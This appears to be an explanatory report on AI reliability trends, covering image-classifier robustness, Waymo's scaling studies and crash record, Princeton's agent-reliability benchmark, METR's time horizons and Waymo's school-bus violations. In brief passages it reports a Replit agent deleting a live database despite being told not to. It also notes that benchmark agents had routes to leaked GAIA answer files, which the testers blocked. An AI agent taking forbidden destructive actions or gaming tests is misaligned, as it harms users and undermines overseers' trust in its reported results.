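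The plateau also depends on which formula the researchers fit. For one of their datasets, a plain power law, which has no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 after 10²⁵ calculations. Two formulas that include a floor place that floor at 0.55 and 0.56 for the same data, which would make a loss of 0.50 unreachable. Pictures that neither the models nor people can recognise are better evidence of a limit than the shape of the curve.

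The record has not changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still lists the same network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 models for this test in July and found none newer than 2024. The highest score Bunzel reports is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a method that adds a step to the record-holding network. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second because a modified attack reduces that score to 73.10%.

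Two years without a new record fits the prediction that further gains will take far more resources. It may also mean that fewer researchers are working on the problem, which a leaderboard can't show.

Robust networks are also less accurate when nobody is attacking. The MeanSparse network classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Some of this gap comes from differences in network design, but when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, the robust ones were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. A car meets far more ordinary scenes than attacks, so the added robustness would usually not be worth the lost accuracy.

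There is some evidence that the method causes much of the remaining error. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the dimension of the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways to vary a picture without leaving the set. Real photographs of a class vary in about 20 ways. An ordinary network's "cat" pictures, most of which look like noise to a person, vary in about 3,060 ways out of a possible 3,072, so they span nearly every dimension of the space. Any photograph of a dog is therefore very close to something the network would confidently call a cat.

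Among 18 networks, those with lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues derived the link between dimension and fragility only for a simplified geometric model. If they are right, larger networks will stay fragile unless a new training method shrinks these sets.

These results don't show that the ceiling for driving is 90%. Pixel changes calculated to fool one network don't occur by chance on a road. Deliberate attacks are possible, and the National Academies cite an experiment in which stickers made a network read stop signs as speed-limit signs. But a car's failure rate depends mostly on scenes that nobody has tampered with.

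### Scaling curves for driving

The robotaxi company Waymo has published two large scaling studies. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict where nearby road users will go and plan the car's own path. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models received data on positions, lanes and traffic lights rather than camera images. They had to predict the next 11 seconds of a scene from the previous five.

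Loss fell steadily as computing increased more than a hundredfold. A power law plus a constant fitted the results much better than a power law alone, which suggests that the curve was levelling off towards a floor. Some of that floor may come from real uncertainty, since a driver at a junction might turn either way. However, the team mainly suspected the limited dataset, overlapping examples cut from the same recordings, and the simplified description of each scene. They did not establish the cause. Training on new recordings instead of overlapping ones, or adding camera images to the input, would help to identify it.

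A driving system can become safer even when its prediction loss cannot fall any further. If a pedestrian has a 10% chance of stepping into the road, no model can predict which time it will happen, but a car whose model correctly estimates the chance at 10% can slow down every time.

The team therefore also let the models drive in simulated scenes lasting 30 seconds. A model failed a scene if it caused a collision, or if its progress along the route was much greater or much less than the human driver's. Failures fell as computing increased, again roughly following a power law plus a constant. This is useful evidence because earlier comparisons between different types of driving model had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving.

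But the failure count weights a crash and an overly cautious wait at a junction equally. Two careful drivers might sometimes fail the test if one were scored against the other, so part of the floor could be harmless differences in style. Baniodeh and colleagues give no separate curve for collisions or for severe ones. They also selected the scenes for variety and interest, so the count can't be converted into failures per mile. They measured average prediction error and a broad mixture of simulated failures, so their results don't show how fast rare, severe failures decline.

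In the newer Waymo study, *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained perception models of 25 million to 483 million parameters to locate vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists from laser, radar and camera data. The largest dataset had about 50 million examples. Bigger models and more data always reduced the loss, but by less and less.

On a public set of Waymo recordings, their best model scored 80.2 out of 100, against 77.1 for the previous best of its kind. The score accounts for missed objects, false detections and errors in the direction an object is facing. Cyclist detection improved by 6.3 points, but pedestrian detection by only 1.1.

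Li and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from more data to poor labels and repetitive driving. People could not label 50 million examples by hand, so another model did most of the labelling. Further training on 600,000 hand-labelled segments raised a 96-million-parameter model's score from 71.5 to 75.7. Label quality may have been a bottleneck, but the extra training and data could also explain the gain. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team would have to relabel the same segments and train again.

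They tested the effect of missing information more directly. Adding camera images to laser data raised the score from 74.9 to 75.7, and adding a detailed map of surfaces raised it to 76.1. In a separate test with laser data alone, going from two moments to four raised the score from 73.3 to 75.7, partly because an object hidden at one moment may be visible at another. Going from four to eight added only 0.7, and cyclist detection became slightly worse. So part of what looks like a limit on a model's skill comes from missing information, which engineers can supply with more sensors and data from earlier moments.

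Other groups have found similar trends in models that go straight from camera images to driving decisions. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and colleagues in which performance improved by roughly the same amount each time the data was multiplied by a given factor, both on recorded drives and when the model controlled the car. For safety, the kind of data a team adds may matter more than the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues that found adding rare scenarios more effective than adding scenarios at random.

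### Average error and rare events

Laboratory curves are useful for comparing causes, because a team can vary one thing, such as the number of sensors, and measure its effect across a range of computation that would take years to cover with successive road releases. The curves are much weaker evidence about serious accidents, because the tests contain so few of the situations that lead to such accidents.

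The recordings behind Waymo's planning study cover 5.6 million miles. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.06 deaths would be expected over that distance with human drivers. The public recordings used to validate STELLAR contain about 40,000 frames, which at ten frames a second is just over an hour of driving.

Average error can also fall while dangerous failures become more common. Suppose a model errs in 2% of ordinary scenes and in half of the scenes of a dangerous type that makes up one in 100,000. A larger model halves the ordinary errors but fails in every dangerous scene. The average error still falls from about 2% to about 1%. A test of 40,000 random scenes would probably contain no dangerous scenes.

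A fixed test can overstate a model's performance, even on ordinary pictures. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the same process as the originals. Classifiers did much worse on the new pictures. If the same process can produce a noticeably harder test, a performance floor measured on one test set may not hold on another, let alone on a street.

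Researchers could get more safety evidence from the same methods by drawing separate curves for rare events. For example, they could add a few hundred unusual costumes to the training data and test the network only on costumes it has never seen. How quickly its errors fell as they added costumes would indicate how many related failures one repair fixes, which growth models can't show. The finding about rare scenarios is a step toward this, but neither of Waymo's studies includes such a test.

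## Laboratory experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task step by step. The model reads the instructions, chooses an action such as searching the web or changing a flight booking, receives the result and chooses the next action. Researchers can repeat a task under nearly identical conditions, which road tests don't allow, to find out whether the agent succeeds every time or only sometimes.

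### The Princeton experiment

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

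Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26. Accuracy rose on the cleaned set. The agents' confidence also looked better justified, because an agent that was rightly confident had counted as overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, but the team switched this off where it could, so for those models most of the remaining variation came from tiny rounding differences and server load. The team then repeated the tasks with changes. In some runs, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions the way hurried people type, with typos and abbreviations. In others, tools returned errors or the data arrived in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record for broken rules,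 such as a refund of the wrong amount.

From these runs, the team calculated twelve metrics in four groups, which it calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in every run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Share of the original accuracy that survives tool errors, new data formats and rephrased instructions |
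| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations in the rest |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

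Rabanser and colleagues therefore use "reliability" in a different sense from engineers, as they openly acknowledge. The engineering sense requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they argue that researchers have not settled any of these for agents. They offer their score as a working substitute until these are settled. In their experiment, the measure closest to an engineer's reliability is accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed.

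### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Customers with identical claims would get different answers. The metric for this problem is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The scale is symmetrical, so one success also scores 0.36 and five failures also score 1. The final score is the average over all tasks.

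An early version of the paper contained a mistake in this formula. According to the project's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula overestimated the spread of the results, so any task with mixed outcomes scored zero, whether the agent succeeded four times in five or half the time. The team also blocked three ways agents could find the answers to GAIA: a file of correct answers in a folder they could open, websites with copies of the test, and a file path that revealed the benchmark's name. Other repairs helped the agents, which had failed every task with an Excel file because of missing software. Results from the early version are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

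Using only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on a task should get a consistency score of 0, but it will often get four or five matching results by luck, and its average score over many such tasks would be 0.2. Even five successes in five runs leave much doubt about an agent's true success rate, because an agent that succeeds 55% of the time achieves that about one time in 20.

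Researchers also use two simpler measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while its chance of at least one success in eight is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check each result and discard the bad ones, but an airline that lets the agent issue refunds unattended needs pass^k.

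The 43% chance of completing a task eight times in a row applies only if the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest also has 90% accuracy, but it completes 90% of tasks eight times in a row. This second agent is much easier to manage because its developers can identify the tasks it fails and either avoid giving it those tasks or work on a fix, whereas the first agent may fail on any task.

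### What the agents did well and badly

On Princeton's leaderboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task and does not always use the same one.

Agents coped well with tool errors, but the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test program then retried the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail about a tenth of the time, so agents had to handle an error in only about 2% of calls.

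Rephrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to only a few sensible actions however the customer words it, while slightly misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but many still give confidence scores that don't distinguish the tasks they failed from those they completed. On τ-bench, ranking tasks by the agent's confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly well. Uninformative confidence scores don't help an agent choose which cases to pass to a human. Suppose an agent fails 10% of requests and hands over the 20% in which it has least confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to success, it will still fail 10%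 of the requests it keeps.

### The claim of a plateau

The paper describes its main result as an "industry-wide plateau" in one place and as small improvements in others. Reliability scores rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. By the Princeton team's measure, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

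A reliability score can stay flat while failures fall sharply, because the team deliberately built its metrics to be separate from accuracy. For example, an agent that always solves 40 tasks out of 100, always fails 40 and solves the other 20 in four runs out of five fails 44% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.87. A later agent that always solves 76, always fails 4 and solves the same 20 in four runs out of five fails only 8% of the time, but its consistency is also 0.87. Robustness can stay flat too, because it is a ratio. An agent whose accuracy drops from 50% to 45% after rephrasing scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81%.

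The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails so regularly. An agent with three times the accuracy, 50.3%, has the lowest consistency on the list. The most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time, so its failure rate is about three quarters lower than the least accurate agent's. Its overall score is 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the least accurate.

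Outcome consistency becomes less independent of accuracy as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for erratic behaviour, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% and above 0.99 at 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their score would become redundant for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are a long way from perfect.

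Their case is stronger as an argument about what automation requires. In *New Paper*, a post about the early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability (three to five nines), so unpredictable failures would still matter in an agent that is right 99% of the time. They do not think language-model agents are on track to reach that level, and they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. The best accuracy on the leaderboard is well below these figures. Failing one task in five is twice the limit for even the weakest safety grade in general industry.

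These benchmarks contain 191 different tasks in total, too few to confirm 99.9% reliability. If an agent solved all of them, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate is below about 1.6%, and only for work that resembles a random sample of such tasks. The small number of tasks also makes slow progress hard to detect. With 26 tasks, an accuracy near 80% typically varies by about eight percentage points depending on which tasks happen to be chosen.

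The newest models on the tracker on 25 November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tracker had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The experiment therefore supports, at most, the conclusion that the pattern of failures on two benchmarks changed little up to the spring of 2026, while the number of failures fell considerably.

### Longer tasks at the same success rate

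METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task an agent can complete, where length means the time the task takes a person. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of its tasks and records how long they take, then lets each agent try every task six times. A fitted curve shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR calculates an 80% horizon in the same way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

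All the estimates below except the last row come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Cotra (2026) reports the estimate in the last row in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
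| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The length of tasks that models can finish doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

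These results are hard to reconcile with a general plateau in reliability. If newer agents still succeed 50% of the time as the tasks grow longer, they must be failing less often on tasks of a fixed length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about half of one-hour tasks. Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart ten months later, would be expected to fail between 6% and 12% of such tasks, depending on the assumed shape of the curve.

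The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths themselves. When METR published its enlarged set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May, it warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable on that set, because the best agents could already do most of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

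### A half-life for agents

An agent that succeeds half the time is no use for unattended work, so engineers want to know what length of task it can complete 99% of the time. METR does not publish this figure. Measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple model could fill the gap. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, however long it has been going. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, with a half-life h equal to the 50% length:

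chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of ten hours has a 6.7% chance of failing in each hour of work. The task length it can complete with probability s is h × log₂(1/s), where h is the half-life. For a 99% chance of success, the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives a task length of about nine minutes.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original task lengths for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% figure, a constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%, nearly twice the measured length. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, it predicts 30 minutes, but METR measured 20. Both agents' success rates fall to 80% on shorter tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

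METR instead fits an S-shaped curve on the logarithm of task length, and the curve's slope matters a lot at high success rates. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 50% length of ten hours. The last column assumes the slope implied by GPT-5's two lengths.

| Success rate | Length under a constant hazard | Length with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
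| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 8 seconds |

Nine minutes therefore looks optimistic, although there is little evidence for either curve in the lower rows. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. If so, cutting a half-hour task down to a few minutes would barely improve an agent's chance of success, and the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to reliability in the range where the 99% length would fall.

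METR's repeated runs suggest why the constant hazard does not fit. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had an even chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of them. Most failures therefore depend on the task rather than on bad luck during a run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces the pattern METR measured, because hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths and easy tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths.

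This is fairly good news for engineers, because a failure that recurs on the same task is easier to find and repair than a random one. It also means that retrying a failed task helps less than the half-life model implies.

The model is still useful for converting gains in task length into failure rates. If the hazard is constant and small, doubling the half-life halves the failure rate on any short task. At one doubling every 3.6 months, each tenfold reduction would take about a year. That would fit Rabanser and colleagues' expectation that each additional nine of reliability is about as hard to achieve as the one before, though they drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

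### Work that a program can't mark

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can mark. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code that passes every test may still be too disorganised to use.

The gap persists in newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than the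 earlier Fable 5.1, but specifically on tasks with checkable answers.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general ability.

These results are consistent with METR's rising task lengths, since a model can improve quickly at both kinds of work and still be much better at one. But they limit how far a failure rate measured on one kind of work can be applied to the other. For a refund, an engineer can define failure exactly and count the failures. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an agent has failed at a research report, and a target of 99.9% has no clear meaning until someone settles what counts as failure.

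### Rare and severe failures

Rabanser and colleagues begin their paper with examples of agents that caused harm in real use. One, made by the software company Replit, deleted a live database despite being told not to. As with driving, average success rates hardly reflect such rare failures.

In the Princeton tests, recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agent completes 67% of tasks without a violation, and the most accurate completes 99%. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

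However, an agent makes only 130 attempts at the 26 airline tasks. Even if the attempts were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three, or 230 severe errors a day for an airline with 10,000 daily requests. The attempts are not independent, because the agent repeats each task five times.

Testers could learn more from the same number of runs by using importance sampling, which engineers use in driving simulators to study cars cutting in dangerously. They could concentrate on risky situations, such as a customer demanding a refund that the rules forbid, but they would need real customer records to weight the results by how often those situations occur.

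The tests use GPT-4o to decide whether an agent has broken a rule, and its mistakes hide progress just as wrong labels do. If it wrongly reported a violation in 1% of clean runs, an agent that never broke a rule would score 99%, the same as the best agent on the leaderboard.

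## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

Driverless fleets encounter the rare, dangerous scenes that laboratory tests mostly lack, and encounter them as often as they really occur. Waymo, which has the longest public record, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. But in the last year of that record, its cars continued to drive past stopped school buses after the company had installed a software fix.

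### The crash record and its human benchmark

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them and includes those that hurt only people outside its car. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
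| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo builds the benchmark by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that such vehicles drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo usually involves only one car from its fleet. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

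One of Waymo's two adjustments raises the human injury rate by nearly half because, according to a federal estimate, the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction probably doesn't explain the result.

The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It seems to matter a lot in San Francisco, where the adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, put the human rate for the whole urban area at 1.27. Even when corrected for unreported crashes, that rate is less than a third of Waymo's 6.71 figure for human drivers.

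A sceptic could reasonably want a comparison that depends on neither adjustment, and Teoh and two colleagues made one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required robotaxi companies to report their crashes, including very minor ones. The researchers read the reports on 736 crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each. They considered 78% too minor to report to the police.

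After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, and they had 81% fewer injury crashes. Deciding what counts as a crash is subjective, but the researchers included every doubtful case. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

A fleet's crash rate in a single city can be unreliable when it is based on few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was at first slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

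Some differences between the robotaxis and human drivers remain. Nearly half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured, although this does not affect the airbag comparison. Neither study adjusts for the time of day. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the fleet drives only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

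The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers.

### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

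Waymo has counted three crashes with a death or serious injury, so at most three were fatal, though the count may be incomplete because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes. It would have only a 0.2% chance of having none, so luck would be a poor explanation if none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal. If all three were, luck would be more plausible, since such a fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's automated cars between July 2021 and the end of 2024.

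Waymo has now driven close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but with several versions of its software and hardware.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car may cause other kinds of fatal crashes.

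### Whether the rate has improved

We can follow the record over time through Waymo's earlier announcements. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites the result at 7.1 million miles. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer than humans* gives the figures for about 22 million miles, and Evmagz gives those for 96 million. The next two rows come from Waymo's own updates, the later one from June 2026.

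| Miles covered | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% fewer | – | – |
| About 22 million | 73% | 84% | – |
| 96 million | – | 79% | 91% |
| About 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| About 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The early rows are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Waymo has entered new cities and refined its benchmark. The last three rows are more comparable. Each is a running total, which responds slowly to change, but we can estimate the result for the newest miles separately. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and for the cumulative reduction to stay at 82%, the reduction over those miles alone must have been between about 81% and 83%.

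The shift towards more dangerous cities has had very little effect on the 82% figure, so it is unlikely to be hiding a change in the car's safety. Phoenix, where the human injury rate is lowest, provided 48% of all miles up to June 2025 but only 34% a year later. Applying the latest city rates to the earlier mix of miles still gives almost exactly 82%.

Waymo's fleet probably improved earlier, between 2023 and 2024. According to Teoh and colleagues' figures, its injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. These rates are based on only 6 crashes in 2023 and 8 in 2024, when the fleet drove over four times as many miles. If the fleet had not improved, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

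The line may have stayed flat since then more because of other drivers than because of Waymo's software. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues found 15 such crashes between a Waymo and one other vehicle, and the other vehicle was behind in 13. If Waymo prevented every other kind of injury crash and these continued as before, its reduction would be about 91%. A car can still affect how often people run into it, for example by not braking abruptly for harmless objects.

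The rise from 92% to 95% in the last column is weak evidence of progress. The same rise would occur if the fleet had three such crashes in its first 170 million miles and none in the next 100 million. At its earlier rate, it would have had about two more, but chance could easily explain having none. The most recent crashes are also the most likely to be awaiting a police report.

### Cruise and the missing mileage

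Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the only other operator with enough driverless crashes in this period for a rough comparison. It stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes and 64 of Waymo's serious enough to report to the police.

The 41 crashes could not be converted into a rate, because other operators publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to, so only the kinds of crash could be compared. In 29% of Cruise's crashes, one vehicle hit the side of another at a right angle, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. Neither difference means much with so few crashes, and the locations also differed, with 78% of Cruise's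 crashes in San Francisco compared with 39% of Waymo's.

Percentages of this kind can also mislead. If a company halves its intersection crashes and changes nothing else, every other crash type makes up a larger share of its total without becoming more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such shares for every company that reports to NHTSA, and acknowledges that this method cannot show which company crashes more often.

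### The school buses

Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and wait. Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and they now record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo's driverless vehicles made some of these illegal passes in the school year that began in August 2025.

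NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while pupils travel, but Waymo declined.

By 17 November, Waymo had finished installing a software fix on all affected cars and believed that they now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. A week later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about 19 documented school bus incidents in Austin, asking whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall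 for 3,067 vehicles, with the update they already had as the remedy.

In early December, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five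 other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The board has not yet determined the cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix of 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations, and that in one Austin case a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing.

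Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports this reply and notes that NHTSA has kept its incident total confidential.

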